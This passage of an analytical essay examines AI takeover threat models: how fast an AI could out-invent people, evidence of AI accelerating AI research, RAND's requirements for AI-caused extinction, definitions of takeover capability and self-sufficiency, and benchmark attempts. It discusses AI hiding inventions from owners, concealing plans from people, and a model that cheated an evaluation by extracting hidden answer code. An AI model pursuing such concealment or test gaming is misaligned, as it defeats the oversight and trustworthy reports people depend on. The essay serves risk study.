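The definition measures results instead of intelligence, so it avoids the problems with IQ. It also requires the AI to deploy what it invents, so a design that nobody builds doesn't count. Biotechnology suits the argument because cells copy themselves, so making more of a biological product takes far less equipment than making more chips.

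A ten-year technological lead matters more as a sign of how fast an AI can invent than as proof of an unbeatable advantage. A laboratory with 2020's biotechnology in 2010 would have had CRISPR, a gene-editing method first published in 2012, and messenger RNA vaccines, first authorized in 2020. It would have made a fortune, but it is hard to see how it would have ruled its rivals. America's early monopoly on atomic bombs didn't give it control of the world, either. But an AI that gained a ten-year lead within months would soon be 20 or 30 years ahead.

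### How waiting limits an inventor

Suppose a research project takes people a year, and a share *f* of that year is waiting that no amount of thinking can shorten, for cells to grow, parts to arrive or patients to react. An AI does everything else *s* times faster. It then needs *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* years. Its invention rate *R*, meaning the years of ordinary human progress it makes per calendar year, is

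*R* = 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. Each year, the AI makes *R* years of progress and people make one, so its lead grows by *R* − 1 years and reaches ten years after 10/(*R* − 1) years. The table shows the results for an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people.

| Share of research time that is waiting (*f*) | Invention rate (*R*) | Time to get ten years ahead |
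|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 91 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 15 months |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.4 months |

Once *f* is a tenth, thinking faster hardly helps. An AI that thought a million times faster than people would need 13 months to get ten years ahead, instead of 15. Cutting *f* to a twentieth instead would shorten the time to less than eight months. At this point, how quickly an AI could get ahead depends more on how much of research is waiting than on how clever the AI could become.

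The table also assumes that nobody copies the AI's results. If people can reproduce each invention *L* years after the AI makes it, they always have what the AI had *L* years ago, and its lead never exceeds *R* × *L*. At a rate of 9.2, the AI would have to keep its work secret for 13 months to get ten years ahead. At a rate of 2, it would need five years of secrecy. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, with the help of spies. An AI that sold its inventions to raise money would let competitors take them apart. If it invented them for a company that used them openly, the human state of the art would rise along with the AI's, and the AI would have no lead.

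### What thinking can't hurry

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, suspects that thinking is only a small part of science. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

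Kelly has two objections to using simulation to get around this. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Someone also has to test it against real cells or bodies, which takes as long as the biological processes themselves. He still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and denies only that results would be instant.

Kelly is right that simulations leave things out, but the omissions are often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. A model fails when it omits something that matters, and in biology it is often hard to know in advance what matters. His collider example seems to claim too much, because people overlook a lot in what they already have. The symmetry in HAWK, for example, was open to inspection for two years before an AI noticed it.

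titotal, the physicist who took apart the story about the falling apple, makes a more technical case in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023). Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a material, but they can't solve it exactly for anything large. Recording the state of one electron on a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points takes 1,000 numbers. Each further electron multiplies that by 1,000, so the 14 electrons of a single silicon atom would need 10⁴² numbers. Researchers use approximations instead. A common one puts silicon's band gap, the energy that frees an electron to carry current, at about half its measured value. Better approximations exist, but often only a measurement can tell which of them works for a new material. A cleverer mind might find better shortcuts, though titotal doubts that it could do without experiments.

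AlphaFold is probably the best counterexample, but most of the waiting was over before it existed. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over some 50 years, mostly by experiment. An AI can move just as quickly in other fields with a similar stock of data, but will probably move much more slowly in fields without one.

Sometimes nearly all the time it takes to develop an invention is spent waiting after the design is finished. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. A machine that designed it in a second would have saved two days. But much of the wait existed to protect patients, and an AI that disregarded safety could skip that part. Waiting therefore probably takes up a smaller share of the development time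 for a weapon than for a medicine.

An inventor can also spend less time waiting by choosing better experiments. Suppose people spend half their research time waiting for experiments, and an AI needs only a quarter as many of them. Its waiting time falls from half of the original research time to an eighth, and at *s* = 100 its invention rate rises from 2 to 7.7. With enough equipment, it could also run many experiments at once. So *f* depends on the inventor as well as the field, and nobody can measure it yet for an inventor much better than people.

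### Harder ideas and more researchers

Research has also been getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the pace of progress in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

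If that trend continued, an AI ten years ahead of everyone would need about 1.7 times as much work for its next year of progress as people needed for theirs, since 2^(10/13) is about 1.7. An AI a century ahead would need about 200 times as much. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would therefore only modestly delay an AI in gaining a ten-year lead, but it would greatly slow one trying to get a century ahead.

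William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that research labor could grow much faster than research gets harder. They estimate that each year human research effort grows about 4 percent, while AI research effort grows more than 25-fold, counting both better algorithms and more chips. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

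A century of progress in a decade is an invention rate of 10. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible only if *f* is below a tenth, however fast the AI thinks. *f* may be that low in some fields, but that seems much too optimistic for medicine or anything else that people have to test on living things, unless AI finds ways to manage with far fewer tests.

### Proofs and laboratories in 2026

In mathematics *f* is close to zero, because a proof needs no materials and no time for anything to grow. AI has made some of its most impressive discoveries there. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply *n*-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, which experts had widely believed was impossible, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

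Even here, someone has to check the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. Formal proofs make checking faster because a computer can verify them line by line, and OpenAI supplied them for many of its results.

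A computer can check a mathematical proof, but doctors need years to learn which drugs are safe and help patients, even though an AI may propose a thousand of them in an afternoon. A fast inventor would therefore probably get far ahead in mathematics and software well before it did in biotechnology, the field that Yudkowsky's definition names.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. It needs no cells or patients, but researchers can judge many ideas only by training a model and seeing whether it improves, which means much of *f* is time spent waiting for chips to finish the training. Kelly also wrote that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data and trial and error. AI research matters more than most fields because an AI that improved AI could raise its own *s*.

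According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), AI agents contributed 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in its research organization. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and names computing power as another limit.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated these figures in November. It estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing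 the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest.

According to The Rundown AI, staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is accurate, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as code.

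Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that researchers' use of agents rose about 900 percent after July, while experiments per researcher almost leveled out. This is what one would expect if chips were scarcer than programmers. A survey in OpenAI's November report is consistent with that. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep their agents, but only 30 percent of its computing power.

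Google DeepMind found even less effect on its overall pace. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code by October, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Amdahl's law explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research overall goes only 1.25 times as fast.

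A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's improved position. AI could have contributed to those gains without speeding up progress, and the head of a lab competing with others has reasons to sound optimistic.

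### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR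 also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling may not sound like much, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast to produce it. Her reasoning is as follows:

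1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows only at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labor. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labor.
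3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. But they may be overestimating it, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Cotra's square-root rule and Amdahl's law can give the same estimate for the present but very different estimates for the future. Under the square-root rule, researchers who work ten times as fast improve algorithms about 3.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result if *f* is about 0.24. The table applies both to even faster researchers, ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

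| Speed of researchers | Progress in algorithms by Amdahl's law (*f* = 0.24) | Progress in algorithms by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.2 times | 32 times |

If Amdahl's law is right, AI research is already fairly close to its maximum speed, unless the labs get more chips or learn to use fewer. If the square-root rule is right, most of the acceleration is still to come. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Both formulas are too simple. Amdahl's law with a fixed *f* doesn't allow for smaller or better-chosen experiments, while the square-root rule lets thinking replace chips without limit. The real speedup is probably somewhere between the two predictions, which are far apart.

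AI assistance may also deserve less credit than METR gives it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody attributed this to AI assistants. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from training models to reason, a year after OpenAI. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, so the dispute is mostly about what has sustained the faster pace since then.

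### A sevenfold acceleration?

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss seem at first to show a much more dramatic acceleration. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a drop that used to take a year takes less than two months.

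The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power it had not been able to use. This wouldn't require any help from AI, and one such jump is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall next year.

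Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader measures of capability show no comparable break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens.

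A rate of about two is therefore much easier to defend than a rate of seven. That rate applies to improving AI, with people still directing the work, and nobody has measured a similar speed-up in biotechnology. At a constant rate of two, an inventor would need ten years to get ten years ahead, but if the rate kept rising, it could take much less time.

### Can a human-level AI stay a poor inventor?

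On the weak reading, the AI has only ordinary skill at invention. One such AI would add almost nothing to the work of the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers, but that limit applies to each copy separately. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, describes a thousand copies multiplying tenfold every year and reaching 100 million after five years. According to the summary, superintelligence could emerge even if each model stayed at the human level forever, as long as computing power keeps growing.

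A hundred million AIs with the ability of an average researcher would outnumber human researchers by about 11 to 1. If they had laboratories as good as all of humanity's, then by the square-root rule they would invent about 3.3 times as fast as people do, and would be ten years ahead of them in a little over four years. No AI has anything like those laboratories, but research in mathematics and much of software hardly needs them.

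Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up would help more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten never gets ten times as much valuable work done. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have accelerated Anthropic this much. Copies of an AI would have some of the same trouble working together, but they could think faster than people if their owners had enough chips.

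An AI that does human-level work will therefore keep inventing slowly only if someone limits how many copies run, how fast they think or what they work on. AI companies have strong reasons to do the opposite, because research is among the most valuable work an AI can do. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

If AI could improve AI quickly, it would probably learn to persuade and hack even if those abilities had been excluded at first. Excluding only persuasion or hacking would not prevent invention. Invention is therefore the most important of the three abilities to exclude, and it is also the hardest to keep excluded.

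Copies that invent for a company would normally hand over what they find, so the owners would at least start with access to the results, and people would advance with the copies. A dangerous gap could open if the copies hid some of their work, or if they moved so fast that people used inventions they no longer understood. Hiding is easiest in software, where an invention may be just a file. In biotechnology, an AI would need a lot of laboratory time, and as long as people ran the laboratory, they would handle the samples before the AI learned the results.

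## How much capability would be enough

How much capability an AI would need to take over depends on its surroundings. It needs somewhere to test its inventions and someone or something to carry out its plans, no matter how quickly it invents or how well it plans. The amount also depends on the outcome, because killing everyone, ruling everyone and surviving without humans are different tasks.

### The same AI in three places

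In *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón expects an AI in a small datacenter to achieve little in the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London. In the jungle, more intelligence would hardly help, because the AI would have no network to connect to and nobody to hire, and it would stop when its generator ran out of fuel.

In Ricón's London scenario, the AI remembers all the public data of its own time, so it could explain vaccination, steam engines and the telegraph to people who had none of them. It would be more than three centuries ahead of everyone without inventing anything, whereas Yudkowsky's definition of a powerful AI requires a lead of only ten years. But London had no power stations and nobody who could replace a broken chip, so the AI would probably fail long before anyone could build what it described. With a reliable power supply, it might do much better than Ricón suggests, because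 any king at war would want its advice.

Ricón finds the danger plausible only in connected societies. Almost anyone today can rent computers without meeting their owner, and people often deal with each other only through screens, so an AI that can generate images, voices and video can pass as human. It could achieve far more in such a society than in the jungle without being any cleverer. On the strict reading, which rules out deception, the AI could still rent the computers but could not pass itself off as human.

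If Ricón is right, the threshold can fall even if AI stays the same, because people connect more machines to networks and buy more robots. People can also raise the threshold by making society more resilient, which Ricón writes might be easier than making AI safe. For instance, if cloud companies checked the identity of everyone who rented a large amount of computing power, a hostile AI would find it harder to get started.

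Ricón also doubts that any single ability determines whether an AI is dangerous. He compares AI to armies, which win through some mixture of numbers, technology, morale, communications and supplies. One army can be stronger than another without being better in every respect. Likewise, an AI with the right mix of abilities could be dangerous even if it were worse than people at some things.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the effect of surroundings as a gap, *G* = *A* − *C*, where *A* is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and *C* is society's capacity to monitor, restrain and stop them. They treat the formula as shorthand rather than a measurement, because there is no agreed scale for either quantity. The gap can widen without any progress in AI, for example if a company dismisses the staff who watch its systems.

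### What it would take to kill everyone

Extinction has received the most concrete analysis. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

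Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people already regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a disaster as extinction if it left survivors who could rebuild the population.

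Nuclear war failed this test. Nine countries have a total of just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that launching them all would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some people alive, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. A rough calculation supports the second point. The world has about 48 million square kilometers of agricultural land, so each warhead would have to ruin about 4,000 square kilometers, a circle some 70 kilometers across.

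The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, though very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. Communities would also cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

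Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the plastic that factories produce each year, but making that much gas would still take an enormous chemical industry, and the AI would have to hide it from international monitoring.

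From these cases the team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

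Vermeer writes that an AI would fail unless it had all four. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but he opposes halting AI development because people care greatly about its benefits. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND's report also has the milder finding that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

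On the strict reading, the AI could not cause extinction if RAND's list is right, because the list includes persuasion. The weak reading is harder to judge, because Vermeer doesn't explain how persuasive the AI would have to be. An ordinary manager can persuade people to build a chemical plant, since many people do that for a living. It would take much more skill to spend several years keeping thousands of employees from asking what the gas is for.

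The need for persuasion also depends on how much of the work people do. An AI that already ran automated factories would have few employees to persuade. RAND's third requirement therefore reflects a world in which people still do most physical work, and it will matter less as robots improve. An AI would also have less need to seize physical control if people handed over the chemical plants themselves.

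### Is extinction too high a bar?

RAND's critics object that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one person for every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that could frighten humanity into surrendering would need to kill far fewer people than RAND assumed. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

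The critics are right that killing everyone is the wrong test for takeover, but their example of the Dutch surrender in 1940 makes conquest look too easy. Germany's army had already invaded, and its air force could have destroyed other cities as it had Rotterdam. The AI considered here has no army or air force unless people give it one. Germany also relied on Dutch officials to run the occupied country, and lost it five years later because Germany's enemies were still fighting. For its conquest to count as a takeover and not only a catastrophe, an AI would have to prevent that kind of reversal everywhere.

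Another criticism is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known dangers. This is a serious weakness for a superintelligence, which might find a fourth that nobody has thought of. It matters much less for an AI that cannot invent, which would have to use dangers that already exist. RAND's analysis therefore fits such an AI better than it fits the superintelligence that most people worried about extinction have in mind.

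### What "unstoppable" means

Definitions of control usually depend on whether people could stop the AI, but they differ in how hard they assume people would try. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the term "prepotent" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. An AI technology is prepotent if releasing it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed that they should.

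This definition does not require general intelligence. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human level or being able to reason about every subject. Simple machines that copied themselves faster than anyone could destroy them might qualify, even if they could not hold a conversation. Critch and Krueger also examine unrecognized prepotence, a scenario in which developers release a technology without realizing that nobody will be able to stop it.

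Some AI safety researchers prefer the term "takeover-capable AI". By one definition, an AI is takeover-capable if plausible interventions in human institutions over the next few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Either the AI might be able to take over by itself, even if outsiders forced its developer to greatly improve its security, or a group of people might be able to use it to seize power almost immediately and then resist any attempt to intervene.

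One objection is that this definition would seem to apply far too early if only China could build powerful AI. It is hard to think of a plausible intervention that would stop China in the long run, since it could make its own chips and put its datacenters underground. But an intervention that merely delays the takeover counts as a success. The definition is meant to identify the time after which even an aggressive response by many governments might come too late.

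An AI can be takeover-capable without being prepotent. Suppose a hostile AI runs in a hundred datacenters and needs three months to take over. Its owners and their governments could cut off the electricity within a day if they all agreed, so it is not prepotent. But if the governments would actually spend six months arguing about whether the threat was real, it is takeover-capable. Prepotence depends on the best that humanity could do, while takeover capability depends on what people are likely to do. This makes takeover capability more useful for predicting danger, though it also makes the threshold depend on politics as well as technology.

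A single human-level AI without the excluded abilities would meet neither definition. The same AI might be takeover-capable if several governments had given it control of their supplies, communications and weapons, because they would need its cooperation to organize a response against it.

Experts also disagree about which combination of abilities would let AI systems escape human control, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided the report. It classes loss of control, which is roughly where an AI seizes power, under malfunctions. It discusses threats to human autonomy, which is roughly where people hand power to an AI, under wider social risks.

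### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that had taken over would still depend on people to keep it running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence, reached when a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first the AIs would only have to keep running. Buildings leak, power lines fall and chips wear out, so the AIs would need robots to repair the power grid and the datacenters. They could then run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. When they ran out of such improvements, they would have to expand physically by mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and constructing buildings and power stations. In the longer run they would need new materials and sources of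 energy, and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes that all of this would eventually require science and technology well beyond what humans have.

An AI that can't invent could therefore never be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, but it might last for years on existing equipment and spare parts. That might be enough to meet RAND's fourth requirement for extinction, which is weaker than Cotra's milestone. An AI that wanted to kill everyone and did not care about its own future would only have to keep running until everyone was dead.

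Self-sufficiency also depends on whether AI has already taken over the work that keeps it running. Developers could create an AI capable of running power stations while people still ran them. If everyone died at that point, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the electricity failed. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI becoming able to do such work and taking it over, because AI companies and chipmakers will want to automate their own work as soon as they can.

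In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* and put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

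Lee is pessimistic about humanoid robots partly because delivery robots have spread so slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small robots were carrying lunches along the sidewalks. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no major technical breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. A humanoid robot is much more complicated than a delivery robot, and it would also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. Lee expects that making hundreds of millions of humanoid robots would take 10 to 20 years, even after someone builds a prototype as good as a human body.

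He also thinks much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because particular workers know which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge, since chip production already limits their growth. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She believes software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can heal after a cut.

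Lee has the better argument about robots, because reliable machines have repeatedly taken longer to spread than early demonstrations suggested. But his examples come from a time when people did all the engineering, and Cotra assumes that AI will speed it up. She also allows for a different route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines that make humanoid robots unnecessary. An AI that remained a poor inventor could not take this route, so Lee's forecast is the better guide for it.

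### How many people would the AI still need?

Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over and stay firmly in control before they are fully self-sufficient, while people still do essential physical work. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He describes a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and receive exact instructions through earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse.

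Whether people could refuse to work for the AI depends largely on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. That many people could halt the systems by refusing to work, and would be very hard to threaten or bribe all at once. If the AI needed only a few thousand people or a few hundred, it could get by with a small group of captives or willing helpers.

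Lee doubts that the number will fall that low any time soon. Robots may do 99 percent of a job, but people still have to do the rest, and they do it in scattered places. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

Nobody has measured this number, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track it over time. If the number is 30 million now, it would fall below 1,000 in about 15 years if it halved every year, or in about 75 years if it halved every five. It seems a better warning sign than any test of intelligence, because it measures how much power people would have if they stopped work. Mapping the supply chain would also show which jobs people should keep doing themselves.

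A later post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits, applies the same idea to whole industries. The question is what would happen to an industry's output if every person stopped working in it.

| Stage | What happens if all the people leave |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Output stops, as it would in farming today |
| Adequacy | Output falls steeply, but the machines keep producing something |
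| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if all the AI were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Chess has reached the last stage, because chess programs no longer benefit from a human partner. After centuries of mechanization, farming has still not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle without people.

Cotra expects AI research to become adequate within a couple of years of 2026, and says she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already were. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. AI production takes longer because it includes the mines, chip factories and power stations. She writes that once AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

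That level is almost certainly more than enough, so it is only an upper limit on the threshold. A government that depended completely on an automated army would already be at the army's mercy, even if people still did much of the mining.

### Attempts at measurement

In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) announced a website meant to track how close AI is to the threshold. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, launched it in January with the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of existential risks. The site collects models' scores on existing tests of nine dangerous abilities and shows which of those abilities each of four takeover scenarios would require.

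The list of abilities comes from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Removing persuasion, hacking and invention affects most of the nine.

| Dangerous ability | What remains on the strict reading |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Nothing |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Nothing |
| AI development | Nothing beyond routine work |
| Deception | Little, apart from staying silent |
| Political strategy | Planning, but no way to win anyone over |
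| Weapons acquisition | Only what someone will openly sell or give it |
| Self-proliferation (copying itself and staying in operation) | Only what it can do on computers it rents or receives |
| Long-horizon planning | All of it |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) | All of it |

On the weak reading, the AI has some of every ability, and the question is how much of each is enough. Otto admits that nobody knows. Researchers have hardly studied the takeover scenarios scientifically, so they can't tell at what scores a scenario would become possible, or whether the existing tests would detect it. Some scores are also out of date. When the site opened, nobody had run RepliBench, a test of self-proliferation, on the newest models for almost a year. A model that scored 100 percent on all the tests might still be far from capable of a takeover, or a takeover might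 have become possible at much lower scores.

One of the site's scales uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and it originally set 100 percent at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Thomas Kwa, who works on the measure, commented that METR didn't consider eight hours enough for a takeover and that its working lower bound was 40. A week later the site adopted 40 hours, which cut every score on that scale to a fifth of its previous value.

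Kwa soon withdrew the phrase "working lower bound" as too strong. He described the 40-hour figure as an initial guess at when to start worrying about AI that copies itself without permission or makes research ten times as fast. He didn't know exactly how METR had chosen it, but pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week of work. To do something comparable with a 40-hour horizon while constantly evading detection, an AI would have to use its own advantages and overcome many current weaknesses, such as its poor performance against opponents and in groups.

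A model with what METR calls a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take human experts 40 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

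| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The 40-hour warning level lies between the first two estimates, so the model is either well short of it or well past it, depending on the estimate. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

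The tests are running out of difficult tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so any estimate near 40 hours depends on a handful of results. METR had already written in January that its revised collection contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and that it was working on harder ones.

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would leave much of the question open. A 50 percent success rate is poor for a secret plan. An AI that attempted five such tasks in a row without retries would complete all of them about 3 percent of the time. A February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues uses a stricter standard. It found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

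The tasks also come from software and research, where nobody is trying to make the AI fail, whereas opponents of a takeover would change their passwords, move their money and call the police. Many human professionals manage projects that last for years, far beyond a 40-hour horizon, and none of them has taken over the world. An AI that crossed the warning level would therefore have lost one of the limitations that make today's systems safer than people, but it would not necessarily have any of the power a takeover requires.

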